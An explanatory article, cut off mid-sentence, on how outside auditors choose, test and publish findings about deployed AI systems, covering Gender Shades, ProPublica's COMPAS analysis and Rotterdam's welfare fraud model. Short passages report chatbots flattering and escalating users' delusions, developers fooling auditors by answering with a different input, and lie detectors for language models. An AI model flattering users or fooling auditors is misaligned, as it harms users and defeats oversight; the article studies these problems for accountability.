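# How Independent Audits of Deployed AI Systems Choose and Publish Their Findings

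## What an external audit of a deployed AI system is

An external audit of an AI system is a structured examination, against a stated question or standard, by people outside the organisation that built or runs the system. That organisation is called the auditee. Universities, newsrooms, charities and public bodies audit products ranging from software that ranks job applicants to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Auditing is much older than AI and is routine in finance, healthcare and food safety. But there are few settled rules about who may audit AI systems or what an auditor has to check, and people use the word "audit" for quite different activities.

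*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and sets conditions for what counts as an audit. The auditor must work separately from the team that engineered the system. The target must be specific, preferably tied to a real product, and not a toy model that the researchers trained themselves. The audit must also serve accountability, which means the auditor compares what the system does with what someone may reasonably expect of it, so that a judgement with consequences can follow. Birhane and colleagues consider an auditor external only if no contract links the auditor to the target. Others use the word for anyone who is not on the company's staff, including evaluators who work temporarily inside AI companies under agreed terms.

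A company testing its own AI system has better information than most outsiders, because its staff have access to the code, the data and the engineers. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA acknowledged this but thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because firms often keep the results private and may go easy on themselves. Industry groups had told the agency that compulsory publication would make firms look less hard for problems. If they are right, that is a reason to keep internal testing private and have someone else test as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also points to a conflict of interest, since the developer who decides whether a system is safe enough to release is also racing to release it.

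In a paid compliance audit, a company hires an outsider to check whether it complies with a law or a standard, such as New York City's 2021 rule on hiring software. The work can be thorough, but the client may control how it is described and who can read it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) describes two cases from hiring. Academics working as contractors for pymetrics, a firm that screens job candidates, examined its code and published their methods and results in full. When pymetrics advertised the study as a "third-party audit", other researchers objected in an open letter because the firm had paid for it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, drew criticism for misrepresenting its auditor's findings and for requiring readers of the final report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

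A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it mainly to compare models. A score of 92% on a general knowledge test helps a buyer rank one model against another, but it doesn't show whether a particular product treats its users acceptably, because nobody has said what score that product should reach. An auditor may borrow benchmark questions, but also has to test a specific product and state how it should perform.

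### Model, developer interface and app

People rarely use a bare model. A model is the trained core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful content. A recital of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*) makes the same distinction, treating models as components that become AI systems only once somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface.

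One of those parts, the system prompt, is a set of instructions that the product's developer writes in advance and the user does not see. It is the main way developers turn a general model into a specific product. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, warns that a developer can also use them to make a well-behaved model act against its users' interests, for instance by telling it to put engagement ahead of accuracy. A test of the model alone would miss such instructions.

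Researchers do much of their testing through the developer interface, or API, because it is cheap and easy to automate. An API lets other software send text to a model and collect the reply. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the web app between March and May 2026. They opened a fresh browser for each question, switched off memory and (where they could) web search, submitted the API and web versions of each question within seconds of each other, and repeated everything five times. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and the API's answers were slightly more consistent from one run to the next.

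The order of the systems changed too. The correlation between the API ranking and the app ranking was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). Wang and colleagues then tried to imitate the app by pasting publicly circulating system prompts into the API. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that a company serves exactly the same model in both places, so some of the difference may come from the model. An outside auditor can't check that either, which is a fairly good reason to test the app.

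Auditors also cannot apply a standard correction for the difference between an API and an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusion. Research assistants graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour (flattery, escalation, going along with the delusion) through the API as in the app. With ChatGPT-5, the app was somewhat worse, and the difference was smaller. When the team retested one API connection two months later, its behaviour had reversed. The study is small, with 14 scenarios for each condition, and its graders agreed only moderately, but the evidence that results can change within months is hard to dismiss. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days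 or weeks of the test.

Accuracy is also only part of what a product delivers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, compared the web sources that apps and APIs display and found that the sites, pages and mix of sources differed. Some failures arise only when components interact. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take aviation as their standard, where inspectors test the whole system to find system-level faults. They screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept 58 that focused on how components fit together. Most of these proposed a method without applying one.

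Sometimes an auditor cannot query the real product often enough and builds a copy from the same model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) accepts this under strict conditions. The auditor should know which model the product uses and what its system prompt contains, avoid testing any behaviour that the product's extra filters are meant to control, and check the copy against the original.

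### The four choices

Every auditor has to choose which system to audit, how to test it, which findings to publish and how to publish them. In a hypothetical case, a debt charity hears from callers that a bank's chatbot has been giving them bad advice about missed loan payments, and decides to investigate.

The charity has a sensible reason to audit one bank's system, because the complaints are about that bank, but the result will not apply to other banks. The charity still has to choose between testing the chatbot on the bank's website and testing the underlying model. It tests the chatbot because its callers used the website.

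For the test, staff write 200 questions in the words a worried customer might use, and they define what counts as a failure. Suppose 30 answers state a wrong fee, and another 50 get the fee right but leave out the bank's hardship scheme. The failure rate, the number of failed answers divided by the number tested, is 15% if only false statements count and 40% if omissions count too. Both figures are correct, but they don't show how often the system fails the bank's ordinary customers if the charity took its questions from its hardest calls. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, advises evaluators to set the range of acceptable results before they run the test, which at least stops them from picking the rule that gives the more striking number.

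The charity then chooses which findings to report. It has also noticed two rude replies and what looks like worse advice for people who write in broken English, and it has to judge which of these its evidence supports and which are worth a reader's time. If it made 20 comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it should expect about one difference that is pure chance, and a reader who sees only that one cannot know about the other 19. Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into finding the harm, naming the standard, measuring, and communicating the result. Their scheme has no separate stage for selecting findings, although that is the hardest choice for an outsider to check.

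The charity must also decide how to publish its findings. It can name the bank or refer to "a large lender". It can offer the bank a right of reply, which is a chance to respond to the findings before or at publication, and it can delay publication until the bank has fixed the worst faults. It can publish all 200 questions so that others can repeat the test, but the bank might then fix only those 200 answers.

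### What an auditor can see

What the charity can establish depends on its access. Most writers use the distinction from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took "black-box" and "white-box" from software security and added its own term, "outside-the-box".

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. The charity has this kind of access, as do most outsiders. Brundage and colleagues report that the majority of third-party assessments rest on public information and public products. Black-box testing can prove that a failure exists, because one recorded wrong answer is enough, but it can't prove that there are no failures. If the charity tested 300 questions drawn at random from those customers ask, a chatbot that gets one question in a hundred wrong would still make no errors about one time in twenty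 (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). Unusual questions left out of the sample would also remain untested.

White-box access lets an auditor read the model's parameters and the intermediate values it computes, calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and train the model further. This makes rare failures much easier to find, and further training can bring out harmful abilities that the developer's safety work had only hidden. White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for flattery, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's intermediate values differ between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use those values to tell the two groups apart, there is good reason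 to think the model will not flatter users based on their politics. Doing this thoroughly for a large model was still an open research problem when they wrote.

Outside-the-box access means access to documents and data, including source code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. It helps an auditor find causes and assign responsibility. For example, a single document might prove that the bank instructs the chatbot, in its system prompt, to recommend a new loan whenever a customer mentions arrears, or that the bank's staff had flagged the wrong fees months earlier. An auditor could not prove either of these by chatting with the chatbot.

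Companies resist both of the deeper forms, mainly because they fear leaks. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose arrangements that other industries already use, such as supervised rooms on the company's premises and confidentiality contracts like those of financial auditors, along with remote connections that keep the parameters on the company's servers. Google went further in 2021, when it argued while lobbying on the EU's AI Act that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as input-output testing.

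The newest evidence suggests that this dispute has no general answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) treat access as one of three resources, along with data (how many queries the auditor may make) and compute (how large a detection program the auditor can train). They varied all three together in three simulated audits and recorded how well the detector performed with each combination.

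In the first audit the detector had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for one group and its average for another:

Δ = | E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, and E is the average. For all but the smaller detectors, more queries cut the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by at most 0.03. This is expected from the formula, because both of its averages are averages of outputs. An auditor can estimate them from outputs alone and mainly needs enough outputs to do so.

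The second audit looked for cheating by a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The detector did no better than chance when it had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, however much data and compute it used. It improved only when Goyal and colleagues gave it access to the model's raw scores and internal layers.

The third experiment tested lie detectors on four large language models, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the models' internals, 0.92 with 100 conversations and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and that layer. So an auditor can make up for some missing access with more data, though on average not for all of it. The detectors also did far worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on, falling from 0.99 to 0.67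 even with full access.

None of these were audits of real products. The researchers built tiny classifiers for the first two tasks, and the lies came from an existing benchmark. Still, the results narrow the claim of Casper and colleagues. By asking enough well-chosen questions, a charity can measure from the outside how often a chatbot misstates a fee, because those errors appear in its outputs. Finding out whether the bank has recognised the charity's account and is giving it better answers than everyone else is much closer to the cheating problem, where outputs alone may be of very little use.

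### Who publishes, and for whom

An auditor with excellent access may still tell the public nothing. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini documented this in 2022 in what they call the first comprehensive survey of the field. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed ten leading figures, and sent a questionnaire to contacts at every organisation. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit.

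In their survey, Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Only seven supplied any documentation, and four supplied results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them, although 82% agreed that auditors should make results, or at least some documentation, public. Third-party auditors, who have no contract with the target, had more freedom to disclose, and half said they always do. When asked who the best auditors were, respondents mostly named people who publish.

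Interviewees also said that some companies avoid audits because their lawyers worry that knowing about discrimination in the companies' products might create liability. 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made. These figures are dated, since the survey came out before ChatGPT. Responses were also concentrated geographically, with 90 respondents in the United States and only one auditor each from Africa, Asia and South America.

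"Public interest" has a fairly precise meaning when applied to audits. The audit is for the public, and the company being audited does not control the question, whatever the auditor's motives. An audit by a newspaper that wants more readers can therefore qualify, while one by a well-meaning university team does not if its contract lets the company remove awkward questions. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and recommends that readers find out whether the company controls which systems the auditor examines, what the auditor may ask about them, and how much of the findings is published. Auditors who control all three themselves usually get less access. Birhane and colleagues add that these auditors, with no contract and little legal protection, are also the most exposed to retaliation by the company and to attacks on their methods after publication.

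## Gender Shades and the practice of naming companies

While Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT, facial analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In her written testimony to the US Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) recalled that the experience led her to found a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League. She also set out to measure whether commercial products had similar faults. With Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research, she tested gender classifiers, programs that label a photographed face male or female. Gender classification is a kind of facial analysis, which describes a face, whereas facial recognition matches a face to a known person. Amazon later emphasized this difference.

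### Choosing the companies

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, chose Microsoft and IBM because both had invested heavily in AI, held large shares of the market and offered public demonstrations. Google had no gender classifier open to the public at the time. They added Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, to check earlier findings that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to work best on those countries' own populations.

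All three companies sold their classifiers through an API to developers who would build them into other products, so the audit could test the same product that customers bought. None of the companies published accuracy figures on existing gender tests, and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use.

Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the audited companies, so for Microsoft at least, the audit doesn't meet Birhane and colleagues' strict test for an external auditor. Buolamwini and Gebru still named Microsoft when they published its failures, and they gave enough detail for others to repeat the audit.

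### A new set of faces

A classifier's score depends on which faces are in the test, and the existing test sets were unbalanced. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled two of them by skin type. In IJB-A, which the US standards agency NIST released in 2015, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin. The figure was 86.2% in Adience, a set for testing gender and age classifiers. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, or about 22 women, so one mistake would change their error rate by more than four percentage points.

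Gender Shades introduced the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Politicians are public figures, and government websites post their portraits under permissive licences. The six countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and most of their people have skin tones near the light or dark end of the range. About 270 of the politicians were darker-skinned women.

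Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and is used by dermatologists to judge the risk of skin cancer. They preferred it to race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and because people in the same category can have very different skin. Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The researchers then merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", partly because anyone who judges skin from a photograph can easily be off by one type. The scale itself is skewed towards lighter skin, since three of its six types cover people usually seen as white. The labellers judged gender from names, titles and appearance, and they used only two labels because the products did.

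### Error rates for combined groups

The researchers ran the test in April and May 2017. All three classifiers did worse on women than on men, and worse on darker skin than on lighter skin. But results for gender alone or skin alone can mislead. Face++ gave the wrong gender for 16.5% of darker-skinned faces, and nearly all of those errors were on women. Its error rate for darker-skinned men was 0.7%, its lowest for any group. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore reported results for four groups defined by both gender and skin tone, an approach known as intersectional analysis.

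| Classifier | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini gave Congress the error rates for women by individual skin type. The highest was 47%, while random guessing would give 50%.

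Microsoft's overall accuracy of 93.7% looks respectable. The overall error rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the test. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the faces, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%, which gives:

(0.213 × 20.8) + (0.250 × 6.0) + (0.233 × 1.7) + (0.303 × 0.0) = 4.4 + 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.0 = 6.3%

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people tested but accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's errors. In a test with the same mix of people as IJB-A, 4.4% would be darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. If the error rate in each group stayed the same, the overall error rate would drop to 2.2%. Microsoft could then advertise almost 98% accuracy even though its product still misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women.

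The higher error rates for darker-skinned women might have come from differences in photograph quality, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and covered the widest range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women in this group were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on anybody else. This is good evidence against photograph quality as the explanation, although only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, since darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

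### Advance notice and the retest

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent their paper to the three companies, with the company names removed. *The New York Times* reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at a conference two weeks later. Telling the companies first was an early use in AI of coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security. Researchers in that field tell a developer about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the developer has time to repair it before attackers learn of it.

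IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, in time for Buolamwini to show its updated results at the conference. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 on the same portraits. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. They chose Amazon because police were using its facial recognition service, Rekognition, and Kairos, a small firm, because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

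| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | no test | 22.5% | no test | 6.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | no test | 31.4% | no test | 8.7% |

The error rates for lighter-skinned men barely changed because they were already close to zero. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at every company. The retest also left out any face that a classifier failed to detect, so it did not measure the kind of failure Buolamwini had encountered with the mask.

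### Whether naming caused the improvement

There is a reasonable case that naming the companies led them to improve their systems. In 2018, the two companies that Gender Shades had not named performed about as well as the named ones had a year earlier. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Raji and Buolamwini also point to competition, because when an audit names several rivals and one of them improves, the others have a reason to follow.

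The missing entries in the table are the main weakness. To estimate the effect of naming, one would take the change at the named companies and subtract the change at the unnamed ones over the same period:

effect = (named 2018 − named 2017) − (unnamed 2018 − unnamed 2017)

Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 19.3 percentage points between the two tests. The change at Amazon and Kairos over the same period is unknown because nobody ran this test on them in 2017. Their error rates may have been falling just as fast from a worse start. All five companies may also have been improving anyway, as the whole field was moving quickly. The two tests were about fifteen months apart, and the named companies did not know about the audit for the first seven.

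Two companies are a small comparison group, and both faced outside pressure. Kairos had read the first audit and discussed it publicly, while civil rights groups were campaigning over Amazon's sales to police.

The timing of IBM's update makes the role of publicity uncertain. IBM released the new version only two weeks after the newspaper article. A company is unlikely to retrain, test and release a classifier that fast, so IBM had probably begun work when it received the private notice. But IBM also knew that publication was coming, and the evidence can't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the expected publicity.

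Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. The researchers had not given the companies the portraits before the retest, but their paper described the set well enough for a company to rebuild it and tune a classifier to match. Not every attempt at repair did good. To get more varied faces, IBM assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces, using photographs from Flickr users who had never agreed to have them used in facial recognition research.

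### Amazon's objections

Amazon replied in January 2019, the day after the retest became public. Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the research "misleading" in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected to the task the researchers tested, the version of Rekognition and the settings they used, and the result they reported.

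Wood argued that gender classification was the wrong task for judging facial recognition. The two features use different technology and training data, and police use facial recognition to look for possible matches to a suspect. He was right that an error rate for gender labels does not measure how often Rekognition matches the wrong person. But Amazon also sold the gender feature, so the finding about that feature is still valid.

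According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs to be checked for harmful bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search. In her testimony she cited an investigation in which the news site *The Intercept* reported that IBM had built tools for searching police video by skin tone and facial hair. Later in 2019 NIST tested how well 189 facial recognition algorithms could confirm whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false match rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. These results support Buolamwini's general concern but don't include a figure for Rekognition, which Amazon had said could not be downloaded for testing outside its own cloud.

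Wood also complained that the researchers had used an outdated version, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. The researchers ran their test that August, before those improvements existed. The objection is fairer when applied to what readers were told in January 2019, since Amazon had replaced the tested software by then. Buolamwini replied that some customers stay on old versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one.

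The argument over settings was about the confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and customers can ignore answers that score below a threshold they choose. Amazon recommended a threshold of 99% for police work, and AWS objected that the researchers had not said what threshold they used. The researchers had counted whichever gender label scored higher, regardless of its score.

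Which answers an audit counts can greatly change its result. When IBM ran its own version of the audit on its updated classifier, it counted only answers with a confidence above 99% and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the retest. Both figures can be right, but IBM's is hard to interpret without the share of faces it left out. That share was probably higher for darker-skinned women. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would remove more of their photographs.

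Biometric Update quoted a sheriff's office that used Rekognition as saying, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used the matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Amazon had also stressed that a person should always decide. But in an open letter quoted in VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*, a group of AI researchers warned of automation bias, the tendency to think a machine's answer more reliable than it is. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 researchers signed, including staff at Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

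Finally, Amazon reported its own test of gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. This may well be true of the November version, but Amazon did not publish the images. It also sorted people by ethnicity, which Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided because skin varies so much within an ethnic group. In a separate test of facial recognition, Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. A threshold that strict will also reject some correct matches, and Amazon did not say how many. Amazon said it could not reproduce the researchers' results, and that they had not accepted its offers to collaborate.

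### What happened to the products

Campaigners used Gender Shades to argue that companies should not sell facial recognition to police at all. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop such sales, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In May 2019, Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police use of the technology until there were laws to regulate it.

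In June 2020, after protests across the United States over racism, IBM shut down its API and left the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its facial recognition until Congress had regulated the technology. The audits probably made these decisions easier to demand, but they came more than two years after the first audit, and the protests are the likelier trigger. Microsoft held back from police sales even though it had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5%. Buolamwini (2019), in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, had warned that such services "can be abused regardless of accuracy".

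## Journalists' audits of criminal risk and welfare fraud scores

Anyone could test the products in Gender Shades by sending photographs to an API, but the public can't test the scores that judges consult when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial, or the scores that welfare offices use to flag fraud. A score alone also doesn't show whether the prediction was right. Reporters have therefore audited these systems through records requests, which are legal demands for documents that a public body holds. With enough records, a reporter can compare past scores with what people went on to do. Occasionally an authority hands over the model itself.

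### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe (now Equivant), scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, using 137 questions about their lives and records. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the software was biased against Black people.

ProPublica chose to audit COMPAS because it was one of the most widely used risk scores in the country, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, because the county was large and used the score in decisions about release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws.

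The county sheriff supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. The reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website to find out who had reoffended, and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelt names can cause scores to be matched to the wrong person, so they checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%.

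ProPublica took its definition of reoffending largely from Northpointe, whose guide said the score predicted a new offence within two years. It counted a new charge that led to a jail booking in that time, and left out traffic tickets, missed court dates and charges for older crimes. This measures arrests, so it misses people who reoffend without being caught. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data will exaggerate how much more often Black people reoffend. ProPublica quotes a Canadian study of another risk score that raised the same possibility.

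COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk", because the company's guide said that both attract more interest from supervision agencies. For defendants with two years of follow-up, the results were:

| Label and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
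| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label, was 44.8% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label, was lower for Black defendants, at 28.0% compared with 47.7% for white defendants.

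ProPublica also ran a regression to see whether other differences between the groups explained the higher scores. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, it found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher-risk label. The adjustment was limited because ProPublica sorted ages into three bands, treating a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same, although age was the strongest predictor of the score.

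### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe disputed the analysis in a letter that the original story quoted. It also gave the reporters the basics of its formula the day before publication, but kept the exact calculations secret. After the story ran, it reanalysed ProPublica's data and published a 37-page critique. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

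The company's main argument was that a higher-risk label meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with that label, 63% of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) reoffended. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, and a score has predictive parity when the share is equal across groups. ProPublica accepted that the figure was about 60% for both groups but replied that the disparity was in the errors. According to a summary by CJI, a US criminal justice institute, a reanalysis of the same data by Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel found no predictive bias by race.

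Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had set the threshold too low by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only high scores made the disparity larger, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk. ProPublica conceded one error, in the records of four people out of 10,985, that did not change the results.

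### How both sides can be right

Suppose a score covers 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 500 will reoffend, and in group B, 300 will. The share who reoffend is the group's base rate. The score works equally well for both groups in two respects: it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend.

In group A, the score flags 300 of the 500 people who will reoffend. Those 300 must make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 500 people in all, 200 of them by mistake. Since 500 people in group A will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. In group B, the score flags 180 of the 300 people who will reoffend and 300 people in all, so it flags 120 by mistake. Since 700 people in group B will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or about 17%.

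The general rule follows from the same steps. If p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the two error rates, then:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

When p differs between two groups, PPV, FPR and FNR can't all be equal across them unless the score produces no false positives or catches nobody. In the example, the score could have a false positive rate of 30% in both groups and still catch 60% of reoffenders in each. It would then flag 300 people correctly and 150 wrongly in group A, so 67% of those flagged would reoffend. In group B it would flag 180 correctly and 210 wrongly, so only 46% of those flagged would reoffend. A judge who treated flagged people in both groups alike would be harsher on those in group B than their risk justified.

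In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's overall false negative rate and predictive value had applied to both groups, their false positive rates would have been 42% and 26%, according to the formula. So most of the gap ProPublica found would have existed even if the score had performed equally well for both groups by Northpointe's standard. The rest arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

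### Choosing the headline

A judge looking at a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which predictive value measures. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the false positive rate, the chance of being labeled a risk anyway. Hamilton, in a law review article on the dispute, treats the choice of error measure as a strategy in the argument.

ProPublica had good reason to report the error rates, since someone can lose their freedom because of a wrong label. It also published the predictive values in its methodology. But the story's subheading called the software biased, which follows only if unequal error rates are the right test of bias. If the subheading had said that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a higher-risk label, Northpointe would have had much less to dispute.

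ProPublica could also have led with the score's accuracy. COMPAS's risk categories ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 64% of the time, and its full ten-point scale about 66%. Northpointe's own validation study cited 70% as a rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy. This shortfall doesn't depend on a definition of fairness, and it concerns every defendant in the county.

ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'* made the database and code public, and others used them to find a mistake that neither side had raised. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the newsroom had applied its two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, so it kept too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to about 36%. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated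 only among people with the same outcome. But it lowers the predictive values, so the 60% figure that both sides accepted was too high.

Later accounts often omit the dispute. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), for example, says the audit "revealed systemic racial bias" without mentioning Northpointe's reply.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

ProPublica had the scores and the outcomes but never saw the model. Seven years later, reporters in the Netherlands had almost the opposite problem. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the newsroom, a non-profit that works with other media, made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries for the code, models and training data behind welfare fraud scores. It chose Rotterdam, whose system was not especially novel, because Rotterdam was the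 only one of the dozens of cities it contacted that would share its code.

Rotterdam had built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Investigators only asked some of them for documents but visited others at home. The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, language skills, the length of their last relationship and caseworkers' comments on their appearance.

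The city first released the code and the list of variables. It released the trained model after long negotiations and the prospect of a court case. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts summarising each variable. When the reporters opened the file behind the charts, they found the individual records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident. Lighthouse Reports took legal and privacy advice, used the data for its analysis and planned to delete it after publication, which the city had also requested.

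The reporters could now run the model as often as they liked. They first compared the real people in the data, asking what share of each group scored in the top 10%, the city's own line for high risk. But a difference there may come from some other trait. Parents, for example, may score higher because they have had longer relationships. So the reporters also made two copies of the data, changed one trait for everybody, and scored both copies. In one copy everyone was a woman and in the other everyone was a man, with nothing else altered. Written out, the second test asks whether

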